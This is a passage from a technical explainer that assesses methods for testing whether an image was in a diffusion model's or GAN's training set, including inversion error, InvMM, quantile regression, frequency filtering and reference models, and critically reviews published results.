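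Theory does not settle the question either. An ideal denoiser would reconstruct a member almost perfectly, but in a real network the sharp pull around a memorized image might make the predicted noise change faster from one step to the next, and such changes are what make DDIM inversion inaccurate. The figure of 0.938 is therefore not evidence that memorized images have a low reconstruction error.

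Applying the usual rule, that a low error indicates a positive, to the perturbed round trip would turn its AUC of 0.999 into 0.001 and classify nearly every memorized image as unmemorized. Before scoring the disputed image, the tester should use images of known status to determine whether a low or a high error indicates a positive, with the same model, prompt, depth and distance measure. This is feasible for Stable Diffusion because Jiang and colleagues have released their memorized and unmemorized images along with their code.

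## Scoring an image by how much optimization it needs

Gradient descent can search for an input that makes a generative model reproduce a chosen image. If training fitted the model closely to that image, the search might finish sooner, leave a smaller error or need a less unusual input. Each of these differences could serve as a score. Researchers first tried the idea on generative adversarial networks, before diffusion models were in wide use.

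### Recovery error in adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, the code z, into an image in a single pass, and the other network tries to tell generated images from training images. To recover an image y, the tester searches for the code whose output comes closest to it:

recovery error = min over z of ‖G(z) − y‖²

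The code typically has a few hundred entries, far fewer than the number of pixel values in the image y. The generator therefore cannot reproduce every image, and the remaining error might depend on whether y was in the training set.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, trained three kinds of GAN on 26,000 celebrity faces and compared recovery errors on those faces with errors on unseen ones. They also tested GLO, a generator trained without an adversary. GLO assigns each training image a fixed random code and learns to reduce the pixel error between the image and its output for that code. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same distribution of errors.

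| Generator | Training images | Median error, training images | Median error, unseen images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.21 |

Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in models that train on a reconstruction loss. However, they could not train good GANs on small datasets, and GLO shows no gap either when trained on 26,000 images. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the difference comes from the type of model or the size of its training set.

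Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, trained GANs on small sets of faces and used recovery error to identify the training images. On a progressive GAN, the AUC was 1.00 with 64 training images, 0.95 with 1,024, 0.83 with 2,048, 0.62 with 4,096 and 0.55 with 20,000. Recovery error can reveal whether an image was in a GAN's training set, but the signal nearly disappears at 20,000 images, which is still a small training set by current standards.

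The optimization itself contributed little. Chen and colleagues also generated 20,000 images and measured the distance from the candidate to the nearest one, which gave the same AUC of 0.95 with 1,024 training images, and 0.51 with 20,000 training images.

They also found that some images are easy to recover with any generator because they are simple. To correct for this, they trained a reference GAN on separate but similar data and subtracted its recovery error from the suspect model's. On models trained on 20,000 faces, with no person in both the member and non-member sets, this raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 for the progressive GAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 for a hybrid of a GAN and an autoencoder.

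The corrected test had an AUC of 0.94 on a variational autoencoder, which learns to reproduce each training image from a compressed version. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) also found GANs less vulnerable than variational autoencoders. Diffusion training also compares the network's output with a target that depends on an individual training image, so diffusion models may be closer to autoencoders in their vulnerability, though neither study tested them.

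### Why step counts and final errors are hard to compare

A tester could optimize a diffusion model's starting noise and count the steps until the output is close enough to the image, or run a fixed number of steps and record the remaining error. The invented figures below show how the two scores can disagree.

| Image | Truth | Error at start | After 50 steps | After 500 steps | Steps to reach 0.005 |
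|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | non-member | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 40 |
| Crowded street | member | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 180 |

The sky image is easier to reconstruct, so it looks like the training-set member both by step count and by error after 50 steps. The ranking by error reverses after 500 steps, so a tester who chose the step budget after seeing the curves could get either answer.

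The result also depends on where the optimization starts. For one of the GANs that Webster and colleagues tested, optimization from a single random start recovered 68% of the training images. With ten starts per image, it recovered 98%. For images that the GAN had generated itself, which certainly have an exact code, the success rate rose from 67% to 96%. A search may therefore fail only because of its starting point. For a different GAN, trained on photographs of bedrooms, optimization could not recover any of the GAN's own outputs.

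The number of steps also depends on the optimizer. Webster and colleagues needed about 50 iterations with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the error, compared with about 500 in earlier work using gradient descent. In a diffusion model, the starting noise has as many entries as the image or latent, so with enough steps the search can reconstruct almost any image, and the final error then depends little on whether the image was in the training set.

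No published study appears to have tested either score as a membership test on a diffusion model. The closest evidence comes from *Finding DoRI*, which studies memorized images and optimizes the text embedding instead of the noise. Its experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and started from the embedding of each image's own caption. Each optimization step drew fresh noise and a fresh noise level, so the embedding had to reproduce the image from any starting noise. An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures had a similarity to it above 0.7, as measured by SSCD, the copy-detection network.

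Before any optimization, a method called NeMo disabled the neurons that seemed responsible for each memorized image, after which the original captions reproduced only 20% of those images. One optimization step raised this to 73%, and 50 steps raised it to 99%. For images the model had not memorized, 50 steps reproduced no more than 2%, and reproducing them reliably took more than 500 steps.

This wide gap suggests that step counts can distinguish memorized images when the search has to succeed from many noise maps. It does not show that step counts can identify ordinary training images, since the unmemorized images were also in the training set. The 50-step cutoff applies only to this model, optimizer and learning rate. After a different weight-removal method, 50 steps recovered only 72% of the memorized images.

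### From one noise map to a distribution

Another approach is to score how unusual the recovered noise is. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) inverts a picture of a church that had been cut into patches and shuffled. The model could still reconstruct much of the shuffled picture, but less accurately, and the recovered noise was less likely under the Gaussian distribution the sampler normally draws from.

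The likelihood of a single noise map can be misleading. The all-zeros map has the highest likelihood, but the sampler almost never draws a map close to it. The all-zeros map has length 0, while a random map with 16,384 entries, the size Stable Diffusion uses for a 512 by 512 image, has a length very close to 128. A single map also doesn't show whether similar maps lead to the same image.

Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting a whole distribution of noise maps and scoring its distance from ordinary noise. For this score, InvMM (inversion-based measure of memorization), they give each noise entry i its own Gaussian, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and treat the entries as independent. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

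InvMM = ½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which means the model produces the image from any noise. A lower score therefore means the image is more memorized.

The table gives the score for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 noise entries when all of them have the same mean and deviation.

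| Mean | Deviation | Contribution of the means | Contribution of the deviations | InvMM (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 82 | 170 | 252 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8,190 | 5,210 | 13,400 |

In the second row, the sampler needs only slightly unusual noise. In the third, it would need noise with a large shift and half the usual variation. Small departures add up over many entries, so scores are comparable only between models with the same number of entries. A mean of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.9 would give a score of only 47 on a CIFAR-10 model, which has 3,072 entries.

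The score is also related to how often the model would produce the image by chance. Suppose ordinary noise leads to the image with probability p. Among all distributions whose samples always reproduce the image, the closest to ordinary noise is ordinary noise restricted to the noise maps that produce it, and its KL divergence from ordinary noise is exactly −ln p. An image that appears once in a million generations therefore has an ideal score of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

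InvMM can only be higher than this ideal, because it allows only independent Gaussians. A score of 252 therefore guarantees only that p is at least e⁻²⁵², roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to matter in practice. Finite scores can be used to rank images, but unless a score is very low, it does not establish that the model would ever produce the image in normal use.

### Fitting the distribution

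Ma and colleagues fit the distribution as follows:

1. Set all means to 0 and all deviations to 1, which is ordinary noise.
2. Draw noise maps from the current distribution, mix them with the image at random noise levels, and measure the error in the network's estimate of the clean image. Call the average error E.
3. Adjust the means and deviations by gradient descent to reduce E + λ · KL, where λ is a weight that starts at 1.
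4. Every 50 rounds (every 10 for the face models), check whether E is still falling. If it is not, halve λ. At all other times, increase λ slightly.
5. At the same interval, draw noise from the fitted distribution and generate images from it. If they all count as copies of the target, stop and report the KL divergence.
6. If no check succeeds within 2,000 rounds, report an infinite score.

Step 2 uses the clean-image error because it gives more weight to heavy noise, where the network determines the image's overall layout. When Ma and colleagues used the noise error instead, the search was much less stable. With either error, E measures how well the network denoises mixtures that already contain the image, so only the images generated in step 5 can confirm that the noise alone is enough to produce it.

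If the weight λ is too high, the distribution stays close to ordinary noise but does not reproduce the image, and if it is too low, the distribution moves further than necessary and the image appears less memorized than it is. With λ fixed at 1, the search failed on 92.4% of the CelebA-HQ faces and 99.7% of the faces from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr photographs. With λ fixed at 0, it succeeded on all of them, as the adaptive method did, but gave higher scores. Stopping at the first successful check also keeps the score down, because further rounds could move the distribution further from ordinary noise.

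Implementations should follow the paper's description of the weight λ rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm subtracts the old and new errors in the wrong order, so it would halve λ when the error is falling.

The copy check compares SSCD embeddings and accepts a distance below 1.0. For embeddings of length 1, this means a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 that *Finding DoRI* and Jiang and colleagues require for a memorized image. This cutoff may also accept close variants, although Ma and colleagues describe their target as exact replication.

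The number of images generated in each check is not stated, and it could affect the score. Suppose each check uses ten images, and a distribution reproduces the target only 80% of the time. That distribution would pass a single check about 11% of the time, but it would almost certainly pass at least one of 40. Confirming each success with a larger batch of new samples would be more reliable.

### Optimizing the prompt as well

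For Stable Diffusion, Ma and colleagues optimize the prompt together with the noise, so the tester does not need the original caption. They assign each of 75 positions in the prompt a probability for every token (word or part of a word) in the 49,408-token vocabulary. For each position, the network receives a blend of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities with some random variation. A temperature setting controls how close each blend is to a single token.

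The search worked best at a temperature of 2, but its prompts were blends of tokens that nobody could type. These blends reproduced memorized images, but replacing each one with its most likely token gave unrelated pictures. At 0.1, the replacement made little difference, but the search failed to capture the main content of the image. Two existing methods that search for real words also failed on four heavily memorized images. A low score therefore matters to a developer checking a model, because it shows that some text embedding leads to the image, but it does not show that a user could find a prompt for it.

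InvMM also counts only the changes to the noise, so any information about the image that the search puts into the prompt is free. In principle, this could give a low score to an image that the model has not memorized. To see how much the prompt can do alone, Ma and colleagues kept the noise ordinary and optimized only the prompt, on three groups of training images:

- 76 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is known to reproduce from their captions
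- 50 images with many duplicates in the training data, which their captions do not reproduce
- 50 images chosen at random

They then generated pictures from 100 noise maps for each of ten optimized prompts, at guidance scales from 1 to 7, and counted the copies by eye. Of the 76 known images, 61 appeared every time with the best prompt, and the other 15 appeared between 5 and 96 times. Three of the duplicated images also appeared (53, 87 and 100 times), but none of the randomly chosen images did.

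The free prompt evidently does not make every image reproducible. The three new cases also show that a test based on original captions can miss memorized images.

### How well InvMM finds memorized images

Ma and colleagues ran the main test on two models. For CIFAR-10, they generated a million images and used the 99 training images that appeared among them as positives and 1,000 other training images as negatives. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, they compared the 76 known images with the 50 randomly chosen ones. All positives and negatives were in the training set, so the test measures only how well the method detects memorization.

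| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Stable Diffusion | TPR at 1% FPR, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise loss | 0.981 | 41.4% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Clean-image loss | 0.180 | 0.0% | 0.992 | 96.1% |
| Change in likelihood when the image is left out of training | 0.418 | 0.0% | – | – |
| Text-conditional noise magnitude | – | – | 1.000 | 100% |
| InvMM with the original caption | – | – | 1.000 | 100% |
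| InvMM | 0.997 | 89.9% | 0.994 | 84.2% |

On CIFAR-10, InvMM finds 89 of the 99 memorized images at the strict threshold, compared with 41 for the noise loss. The two methods' AUCs differ by less than 0.02.

The clean-image loss does worse than chance, because the memorized images usually have a higher loss than the others. A likely cause is the weighting, which multiplies the squared noise error by (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ. This factor is about 24,000 at the last noise level of the standard linear schedule, where the network can do little better than predict an average image, so the loss mostly measures how far an image is from the average. On Stable Diffusion, the factor is only about 215, and the captions give the network a strong hint about memorized images even in heavy noise.

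The CIFAR-10 result also depends on human judgment. SSCD was often wrong about whether such small images were copies, so Ma and colleagues reviewed the errors by hand and corrected the stopping points and scores. They do not say whether the reviewer knew which images were positives.

The search failed to invert more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, even with λ fixed at 0. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. But Song and colleagues reconstructed unseen CIFAR-10 images almost exactly with plain DDIM inversion, so suitable noise probably exists for most of these images. An infinite score may therefore mean only that the search failed to find a Gaussian region that works.

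On Stable Diffusion, the other scores in the table used the original captions. InvMM also separated the groups perfectly with those captions, and without them it found 64 of the 76 memorized images. Ma and colleagues suggest that some images count as unmemorized only because nobody has found the right prompt for them. Their experiment with optimized prompts does not support this for the group that served as negatives, since it produced none of those 50 images. Errors in the score are a simpler explanation.

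With 50 negatives, a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows no false positives. Even with none, the true rate could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The 84.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about performance at a 1% false positive rate.

### Duplicates and training length

A measure of memorization should change with the conditions that cause memorization. Ma and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on 2,500 CelebA-HQ faces and 6,000 FFHQ faces, repeating some images from each set 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. As the number of repetitions rose, InvMM fell and copies became more common among 10,000 generated images. On the FFHQ model, the generated images included copies of two training images with 5 repetitions, 186 with 10 and 375 with 20. Removing duplicates had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10 and on Stable Diffusion, whose developers deduplicated the training set between v1.4 and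 v2.1.

Longer training also lowered the scores. Dataset size seemed to make little difference when the number of passes was the same, and Ma and colleagues conclude that size does not itself cause memorization. But their counts of generated copies suggest that it does matter. After 3,772 passes, the model trained on 250 CelebA-HQ faces had reproduced 181 of them, while the model trained on 2,500 had reproduced only three. This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that networks with more training images start copying later, even when they have processed each image equally often.

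The same counts allow a harder test of whether InvMM identifies the particular images that a model copies. If a model copied 181 images, one can take the 181 images with the lowest scores and count how many of them the model copied. Ma and colleagues report this agreement as a ratio. The numbers below, for the model trained on 250 faces, are calculated from that ratio.

| Passes | Images copied | Also among the lowest scores | Expected by chance |
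|---|---|---|---|
| 1,886 | 9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2,829 | 120 | 59 | 58 |
| 3,772 | 181 | 131 | 131 |

These results agree with the copies about as well as a random ranking would, although Ma and colleagues describe them as consistent with the copies. The agreement rises with longer training only because the two lists cover more of the 250 images. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, 89 of the 99 copied images had scores among the 99 lowest, where a random ranking would put about nine.

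The difference may be partly because CIFAR-10 contains duplicates, so a few images are far more memorized than the rest. The 250 faces all had the same amount of training, and whether a face appeared among 10,000 samples was partly luck. On this evidence, InvMM can compare models and pick out images that a model has memorized much more than others. It has not been shown to rank similar images within one heavily trained model.

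### Cost and blind spots

InvMM requires the model's weights and a lot of computation. Scoring one image takes up to 2,000 rounds of 16 noise maps each, or 32,000 network evaluations with gradients, plus complete generations for the copy checks. SecMI takes 12 evaluations per image, and a 50-step round trip takes 100. A developer could run InvMM on a list of suspicious images, but hardly on a whole training set.

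The independent Gaussians are a simplification, and Ma and colleagues report many signs that the true set of suitable noise maps is more complicated. For example, an image might appear whenever neighbouring noise entries have similar values, whatever those values are. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this relationship, so the search has to hold each entry near a particular value, which raises the score and can make the image seem less memorized than it is. They propose replacing the Gaussians with a generative network that could learn the shape of this set.

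The copy check also limits what the score can detect. *Finding DoRI* distinguishes exact copies from template copies, in which the model repeats only part of a picture, such as the background or one object. It reports that scores based on SSCD do not measure template copies correctly. A photograph could therefore get a high InvMM score even if the model reproduces its composition with a different product in the foreground.

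### Unseen images that score as more memorized than members

Ma and colleagues also tested whether InvMM identifies members, and compared it with SecMI, which measures how much the predicted noise changes over one inversion step. They used the model trained on 6,000 FFHQ faces. Both scores separated members from unseen images better after longer training and with more duplicates, but SecMI separated them better than InvMM.

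The size of SecMI's lead is uncertain because the 600 training images came from FFHQ and the 250 unseen images from CelebA-HQ, so either score may partly reflect which dataset an image came from.

Some unseen faces had lower InvMM scores than some members, meaning that the noise needed to reproduce those unseen faces was less unusual. For the model trained for 1,784 passes, Ma and colleagues examined the two unseen faces with the lowest scores. The noise fitted to each face generated images nearly identical to the original.

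Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difference between training loss and visual similarity. Unseen faces had higher losses than members under ordinary noise, as a membership test requires. But the loss at which a generated picture becomes a recognizable copy varies from image to image. They found that some unseen faces could be reproduced at losses too high to reproduce some members. A plain, evenly lit portrait might still be recognizable with a larger error than one with detailed hair or a busy background, although they did not test which features matter.

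The model cannot have memorized these unseen faces, so their low scores must have another cause. The search adjusts a separate mean for each entry of the latent, which is enough to shift the noise towards a particular face, and an ordinary-looking face may need only small changes to those means. Subtracting a reference model's score, as Chen and colleagues did for GANs, might correct for this, but nobody appears to have tried it with InvMM.

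## Images outside the training set that score as members

Any inversion score can rank an unseen image above a member, as InvMM did with some faces. The score measures how well the model handles an image, and a model can handle an image well without having trained on it. The image may be very plain, closely resemble the training images, or come from the model itself. Some inversion methods can also reconstruct almost any photograph.

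### Visually simple images

The error tends to rise with the amount of fine detail in an image, for both members and non-members. In a noised picture of a clear sky, almost all the fine variation must be noise, so a network can predict the noise well even if it never trained on that picture. Gravel is harder because its texture looks like noise.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, measured this with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. For each image, they calculated the share of total energy in the fine waves. They then looked at the images that three tests had misclassified, on a pixel model of CIFAR-100 and on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on COCO. The table gives the average shares.

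| Test | Members missed, CIFAR-100 | Non-members flagged, CIFAR-100 | Members missed, COCO | Non-members flagged, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.604 | 0.424 |
| PIA | 0.267 | 0.182 | 0.616 | 0.422 |
| SecMI | 0.269 | 0.194 | 0.632 | 0.517 |

The members and non-members came from the same collection, so their average detail should have been similar. Yet the members that each test missed had much more fine detail than the non-members it wrongly flagged. (Lian and colleagues drew the line between coarse and fine differently for the two datasets, so the CIFAR-100 and COCO figures are not comparable with each other.)

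To check for this, a tester can calculate the same share for the disputed image and then score unseen images with a similar share. If many of them also fall below the threshold, a low score for the disputed image is only weak evidence that it was in the training set. A rougher measure of detail is the image's file size after lossless compression, provided all the images have the same resolution.

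### Near-duplicates of training images

At low noise, the ideal denoiser's error on an unseen image is the distance from that image to the nearest training image. That distance was 0.30 per pixel value in the earlier example, but it might be only 0.02 for a resaved copy of a training photograph. The copy's error would then be much closer to a member's error of zero than to the 0.30 of an ordinary unseen image. Trained networks fit individual images less closely than the ideal denoiser does, which makes the copy even harder to tell from the original.

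Jiang and colleagues edited memorized images and found that their distance score still detected most of them. This is a strength in a memorization test, but the edited files were almost certainly not in the training set. Using the same scores as evidence of membership would therefore have given the wrong answer for nearly all the flagged files.

A tester can crop the disputed image slightly, resave it at lower quality and shift its colours, then compare the scores of these copies with the original's. If the copies score as low as the original, the test can't show which version of the picture was in the training set. If the original scores much lower than all of them, that is some evidence that the training set contained that exact file. The edits also change the amount of detail, which can affect the score, so the tester should make the same edits to unseen images and measure how much their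 scores change. If the training set is public, a better method is to search it directly for near-duplicates with a copy-detection network such as SSCD.

### Densely sampled subjects

A photograph of the Eiffel Tower from the usual viewpoint may resemble thousands of training images even if none of them is a near-duplicate. The same is true of passport-style portraits and product photos on a white background. A model learns what such pictures have in common, which lowers its error on all of them, including those it wasn't trained on. Do and Alabi added the crowding term to DIME to catch a related case, in which the average of several training images is close to an image outside the training set.

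The evidence from large models is indirect. *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports an experiment that generated pictures of 1,000 ImageNet categories and grouped the categories by how often each occurs in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. When the starting noise came from DDIM inversion of example pictures, a classifier recognized 98.5% of the results for categories with more than a million images and 85.1% for those with fewer than 10,000. This suggests that models represent common subjects better, but the experiment measured the quality of new pictures rather than the inversion error of existing ones.

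Photographs taken after the model's release cannot have been in its training set, so they can be compared with the disputed photograph. If the disputed photograph's inversion error is not clearly lower than that of later photographs of the same subject from a similar viewpoint, its low error probably comes from the subject.

### Images the model generated

An image that a model generated with the DDIM sampler has an exact starting noise for inversion to recover. Jiang and colleagues noted that such images are easy to recover whether or not the model memorized anything. Verma and colleagues found that the inward pull around a model's generated images closely follows the pull around its training images, which suggests that scores designed to detect membership may also fail to distinguish the two.

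An image outside the training set can easily score as a member in a real dispute. Suppose an illustrator used Stable Diffusion to finish a picture in 2024, forgot having done so, and later tested the picture on a version of the model released in 2022. The inversion error might well be low, although the picture did not exist when the model was trained.

An image made after a model's release cannot have been in its training set. When the date is unknown, a tester can encode and decode the image with the model's autoencoder alone. An image that came from the same decoder should change unusually little. Plain images also change little, so the tester should compare the result with those for photographs that have a similar amount of detail. If several models share the autoencoder, a small change does not show which of them produced the image.

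### Inversion with too many free parameters

The choice of inversion method can also produce false positives. Null-text inversion can adjust about 59,000 numbers at each of its 50 steps, solely to bring the 16,384 entries of a latent to their recorded values, so it can reconstruct an image with low error even if the image was not in the training set.

Mokady and colleagues tested the method on 100 captioned photographs chosen at random from the COCO validation set. With ten adjustments per step, which took about two minutes per photograph, the average reconstruction was almost as accurate as the autoencoder's. Five adjustments per step also produced high-quality reconstructions. When they replaced each caption with one chosen at random from the dataset, the reconstructions still came close to the autoencoder's limit.

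The experiment was about photo editing, so it did not include a check of whether any of the photographs were in Stable Diffusion's training set. This hardly affects the conclusion, because if randomly chosen photographs can be reconstructed almost perfectly even with the wrong captions, images from the training set can't be reconstructed much more accurately.

Measuring how much optimization an image needed may not make the test reliable. *Negative-prompt Inversion* derives that the optimized null embedding should end up close to the prompt's embedding. If so, how far the null embedding moves depends largely on the caption the tester chose. *Wavelet-Guided Acceleration of Text Inversion in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2024) describes a program that uses an image's coarse and fine detail to predict when the optimization can stop, which suggests that the number of steps needed partly reflects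 how detailed the image is.

A method that stores no embeddings can have the same weakness. The method in *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* searches only for the noise, using a fast root-finding technique and a penalty that keeps the noise plausible. Across all 5,000 images in the COCO validation set, its reconstructions were also, on average, nearly as accurate as the autoencoder allows.

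Reconstruction becomes much harder when one embedding has to work for many noise maps. When Mokady and colleagues optimized the null embedding with fresh random noise instead of a fixed inversion path, the results were worse than plain DDIM inversion. A method that reconstructs arbitrary photographs may therefore fail once it has to reproduce them from any starting noise, as the prompt search in *Finding DoRI* does. Before using any inversion method as a test, the tester should run it on photographs taken that week. If the method reconstructs them as well as it does the disputed image, the reconstruction is not evidence of membership.

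### Comparing an image with similar unseen images

The most direct way to correct for plain images and common subjects is to compare an image's error with the errors of unseen images of the same kind. The invented figures below are for a plain logo from outside the training set and a detailed photograph from inside it. For each, the tester has also scored 200 unseen images of the same kind.

| | Logo | Photograph |
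|---|---|---|
| Truth | non-member | member |
| Error | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Median error of 200 similar unseen images | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Similar unseen images with a lower error | 116 | 1 |
| Threshold that flags 1% of similar unseen images | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| Result | not flagged | flagged |

Judged by raw error, the logo looks far more like a member than the photograph does. Any single threshold high enough to catch the photograph would also flag this logo and at least 116 of the unseen ones. Compared with other images of the same type, though, the logo's error is ordinary, while the photograph's is among the lowest two of 201. An unseen photograph would rank that low only about 1% of the time.

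Deciding which images are similar enough to compare is difficult. A tester who picks the comparison images after seeing the scores could get either result, member or non-member, and some images have few obvious counterparts.

### Quantile regression

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*, leave the choice of similar images to a neural network. Their test has four steps:

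1. Collect images from the same population as the training set that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one on the suspect model. They use the SecMI error at t = 50.
3. Train a small network to look at an image and predict its threshold, the error below which only a share α of such unseen images would fall.
4. Flag the disputed image if its error is at or below the threshold predicted for it.

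Step 3 works because of the way the network's mistakes are penalized. For a predicted threshold q and an observed error ℓ, the penalty (called the pinball loss) is

(1 − α) · (q − ℓ) if ℓ ≤ q

α · (ℓ − q) if ℓ > q

With α = 0.01, a threshold q that is too high is penalized 99 times as much per unit as one that is too low. If a share F of the unseen images' errors fall below q, raising q slightly adds (1 − α) · F per unit to the average penalty and removes α · (1 − F). These amounts are equal when F = α, so the best threshold flags 1% of unseen images.

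This loss is hard to minimize, so Tang and colleagues train seven very small networks on random resamples of the data and flag an image as a member when at least four vote for it. If each network wrongly flags 1% of non-members, a non-member receives 0.07 votes on average. At most 0.07/4, or 1.75%, of non-members can then receive four votes, so voting cannot raise the false positive rate far above the 1% target.

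The table compares their method with a single threshold applied to the same error.

| Training data | TPR at 1% FPR, single threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, quantile regression | TPR at 0.1% FPR, single threshold | TPR at 0.1% FPR, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 99.94% | 0.7% | 99.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.1% | 99.89% | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.0% | 99.99% | 0.3% | 99.98% |
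| STL-10 | 5.8% | 99.98% | 0.6% | 99.98% |

These results are hard to accept as reported. To produce them, a network with 5,666 parameters would have to predict the error of an unseen image so precisely that almost every member's error falls below the prediction. Even Duan and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on labelled members, found only 38.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate on the same CIFAR-10 model. Tang and colleagues also plot results at a false positive rate of 0.001%. The CIFAR-10 split left 25,000 images outside the training set, and 0.001% of those is a quarter of one image, so there are too few images to verify a rate that low. The idea is sound, but someone should replicate the size of the improvement before anyone relies on it.

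The method also needs many unseen images from the right population. The 1% false positive rate is an average over that population, so if the images are mostly photographs, the rate for logos could be much higher. A tester can detect this by measuring the rate separately on unseen logos. Near-duplicates are a harder problem because a resaved copy of a training photograph, like the original, has a lower error than the network predicts for a similar unseen image.

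Tang and colleagues tested only small models that generate 32-by-32-pixel images. Their results don't show that quantile regression could recover a signal that a large model barely contains.

### Filtering out fine detail

Lian and colleagues take a simpler approach to plain images. Since fine detail makes the error vary for reasons unrelated to membership, they reduce its weight in the score:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the model's prediction and to the target.
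2. Multiply every wave with a frequency above a cutoff radius of 5 by 0.2, and leave the coarser waves alone.
3. Transform both back and measure the distance between them as usual.

The Fourier transform is linear, so filtering the difference between prediction and target once gives the same result as filtering each separately. The filter needs no extra model evaluations or comparison images.

The table shows its effect on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on 2,500 COCO images and on the original model. The tests of the original model used LAION-mi, a set of members and non-members matched to look alike.

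| Score | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC with filter, fine-tuned | TPR at 1% FPR, fine-tuned | TPR at 1% FPR with filter, fine-tuned | AUC, original | AUC with filter, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.879 | 0.983 | 4.8% | 42.0% | 0.528 | 0.531 |
| SecMI | 0.894 | 0.957 | 16.8% | 27.4% | 0.510 | 0.519 |
| PIA | 0.729 | 0.831 | 5.2% | 16.6% | 0.520 | 0.521 |

The gains on the fine-tuned model are large, especially for the loss. They shrink when the model trains for half as long, with the filtered loss reaching an AUC of 0.754 and identifying 5.4% of members at 1% FPR. On the original model, the filter makes almost no difference because the scores are close to chance even without it.

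Lian and colleagues compared filter settings on the same COCO data, so the best figure is slightly optimistic. The exact choice matters little, though, because the AUC of the loss stayed above 0.94 for cutoffs from 3 to 10 and multipliers from 0 to 0.3. A cutoff of 1 with a multiplier of 0 removed too much and lowered the AUC to 0.739, which is worse than no filter.

The filter may not help on every model. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing the decoded images made the loss and PIA less accurate on Stable Diffusion, so it may matter where the tester applies the filter. The filter also doesn't compare the candidate with anything. A flat logo has simple shapes as well as little fine detail, so it may keep much of its advantage after filtering. A tester should still score unseen images of the same kind with the filter on.

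### Comparing the suspect model with a second model

Another correction keeps the image and changes the model. The tester scores the image on the suspect model and on a reference model that never trained on it, then takes the difference:

corrected score = error on the suspect model − error on the reference model

One correction is to subtract an image's error on a reference model from its error on the suspect model. The difference should be near zero for a plain logo, which should have a low error on both models, and negative for a member, which should have a lower error on the suspect model. Chen and colleagues' correction for GANs worked this way.

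A more thorough version trains several reference models, usually called shadow models, on random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the disputed image. The tester can then see whether the suspect model more closely resembles the models trained with the image or those trained without it. Tang and colleagues cite two attacks on CIFAR-10 that combine shadow models with gradients. These found 99.7% and 97.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 82.9% and 58.6% at a rate of 0.1%.

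The main obstacle to using shadow models is computing time. Tang and colleagues estimate that training six of them for Tiny-ImageNet would take 12 days on one graphics card, compared with 32 minutes for eight of their regression networks. Those shadow models would be trained only on small images, and nobody is likely to retrain a model as large as Stable Diffusion several times to test one photograph.

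Existing models seldom work well as the reference model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on images from the same web collection, so if one trained on the photograph, the other may have too. A model from another company probably has a different autoencoder and architecture, which would also affect the difference in error. The tester would also need to know that the reference model wasn't trained on the photograph, and developers seldom publish that information.

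A photograph newer than the reference model cannot be in that model's training set. A suspect model that trained on the photograph must be newer than both, so the two models probably differ in design. To see how much this matters, the tester can compute the difference between the two models' inversion errors on images newer than both models, which neither can have trained on. If those differences vary widely, a large difference for the disputed photograph is weak evidence that the suspect model trained on it.

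Comparing an image's inversion error under two models works best when one is a fine-tuned version of the other and the base model is public. The two models share an autoencoder and an architecture, and the difference in error measures what fine-tuning added even if the base model had already trained on the image. However, fine-tuning on watercolours may lower the error on all watercolours, so the tester should also compute the difference for watercolours that were not in the fine-tuning set.

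A reference model solves the problem of near-duplicates only if it was trained on the near-duplicate and not on the disputed file, which requires control over its training data.

### Changing the caption instead of the image

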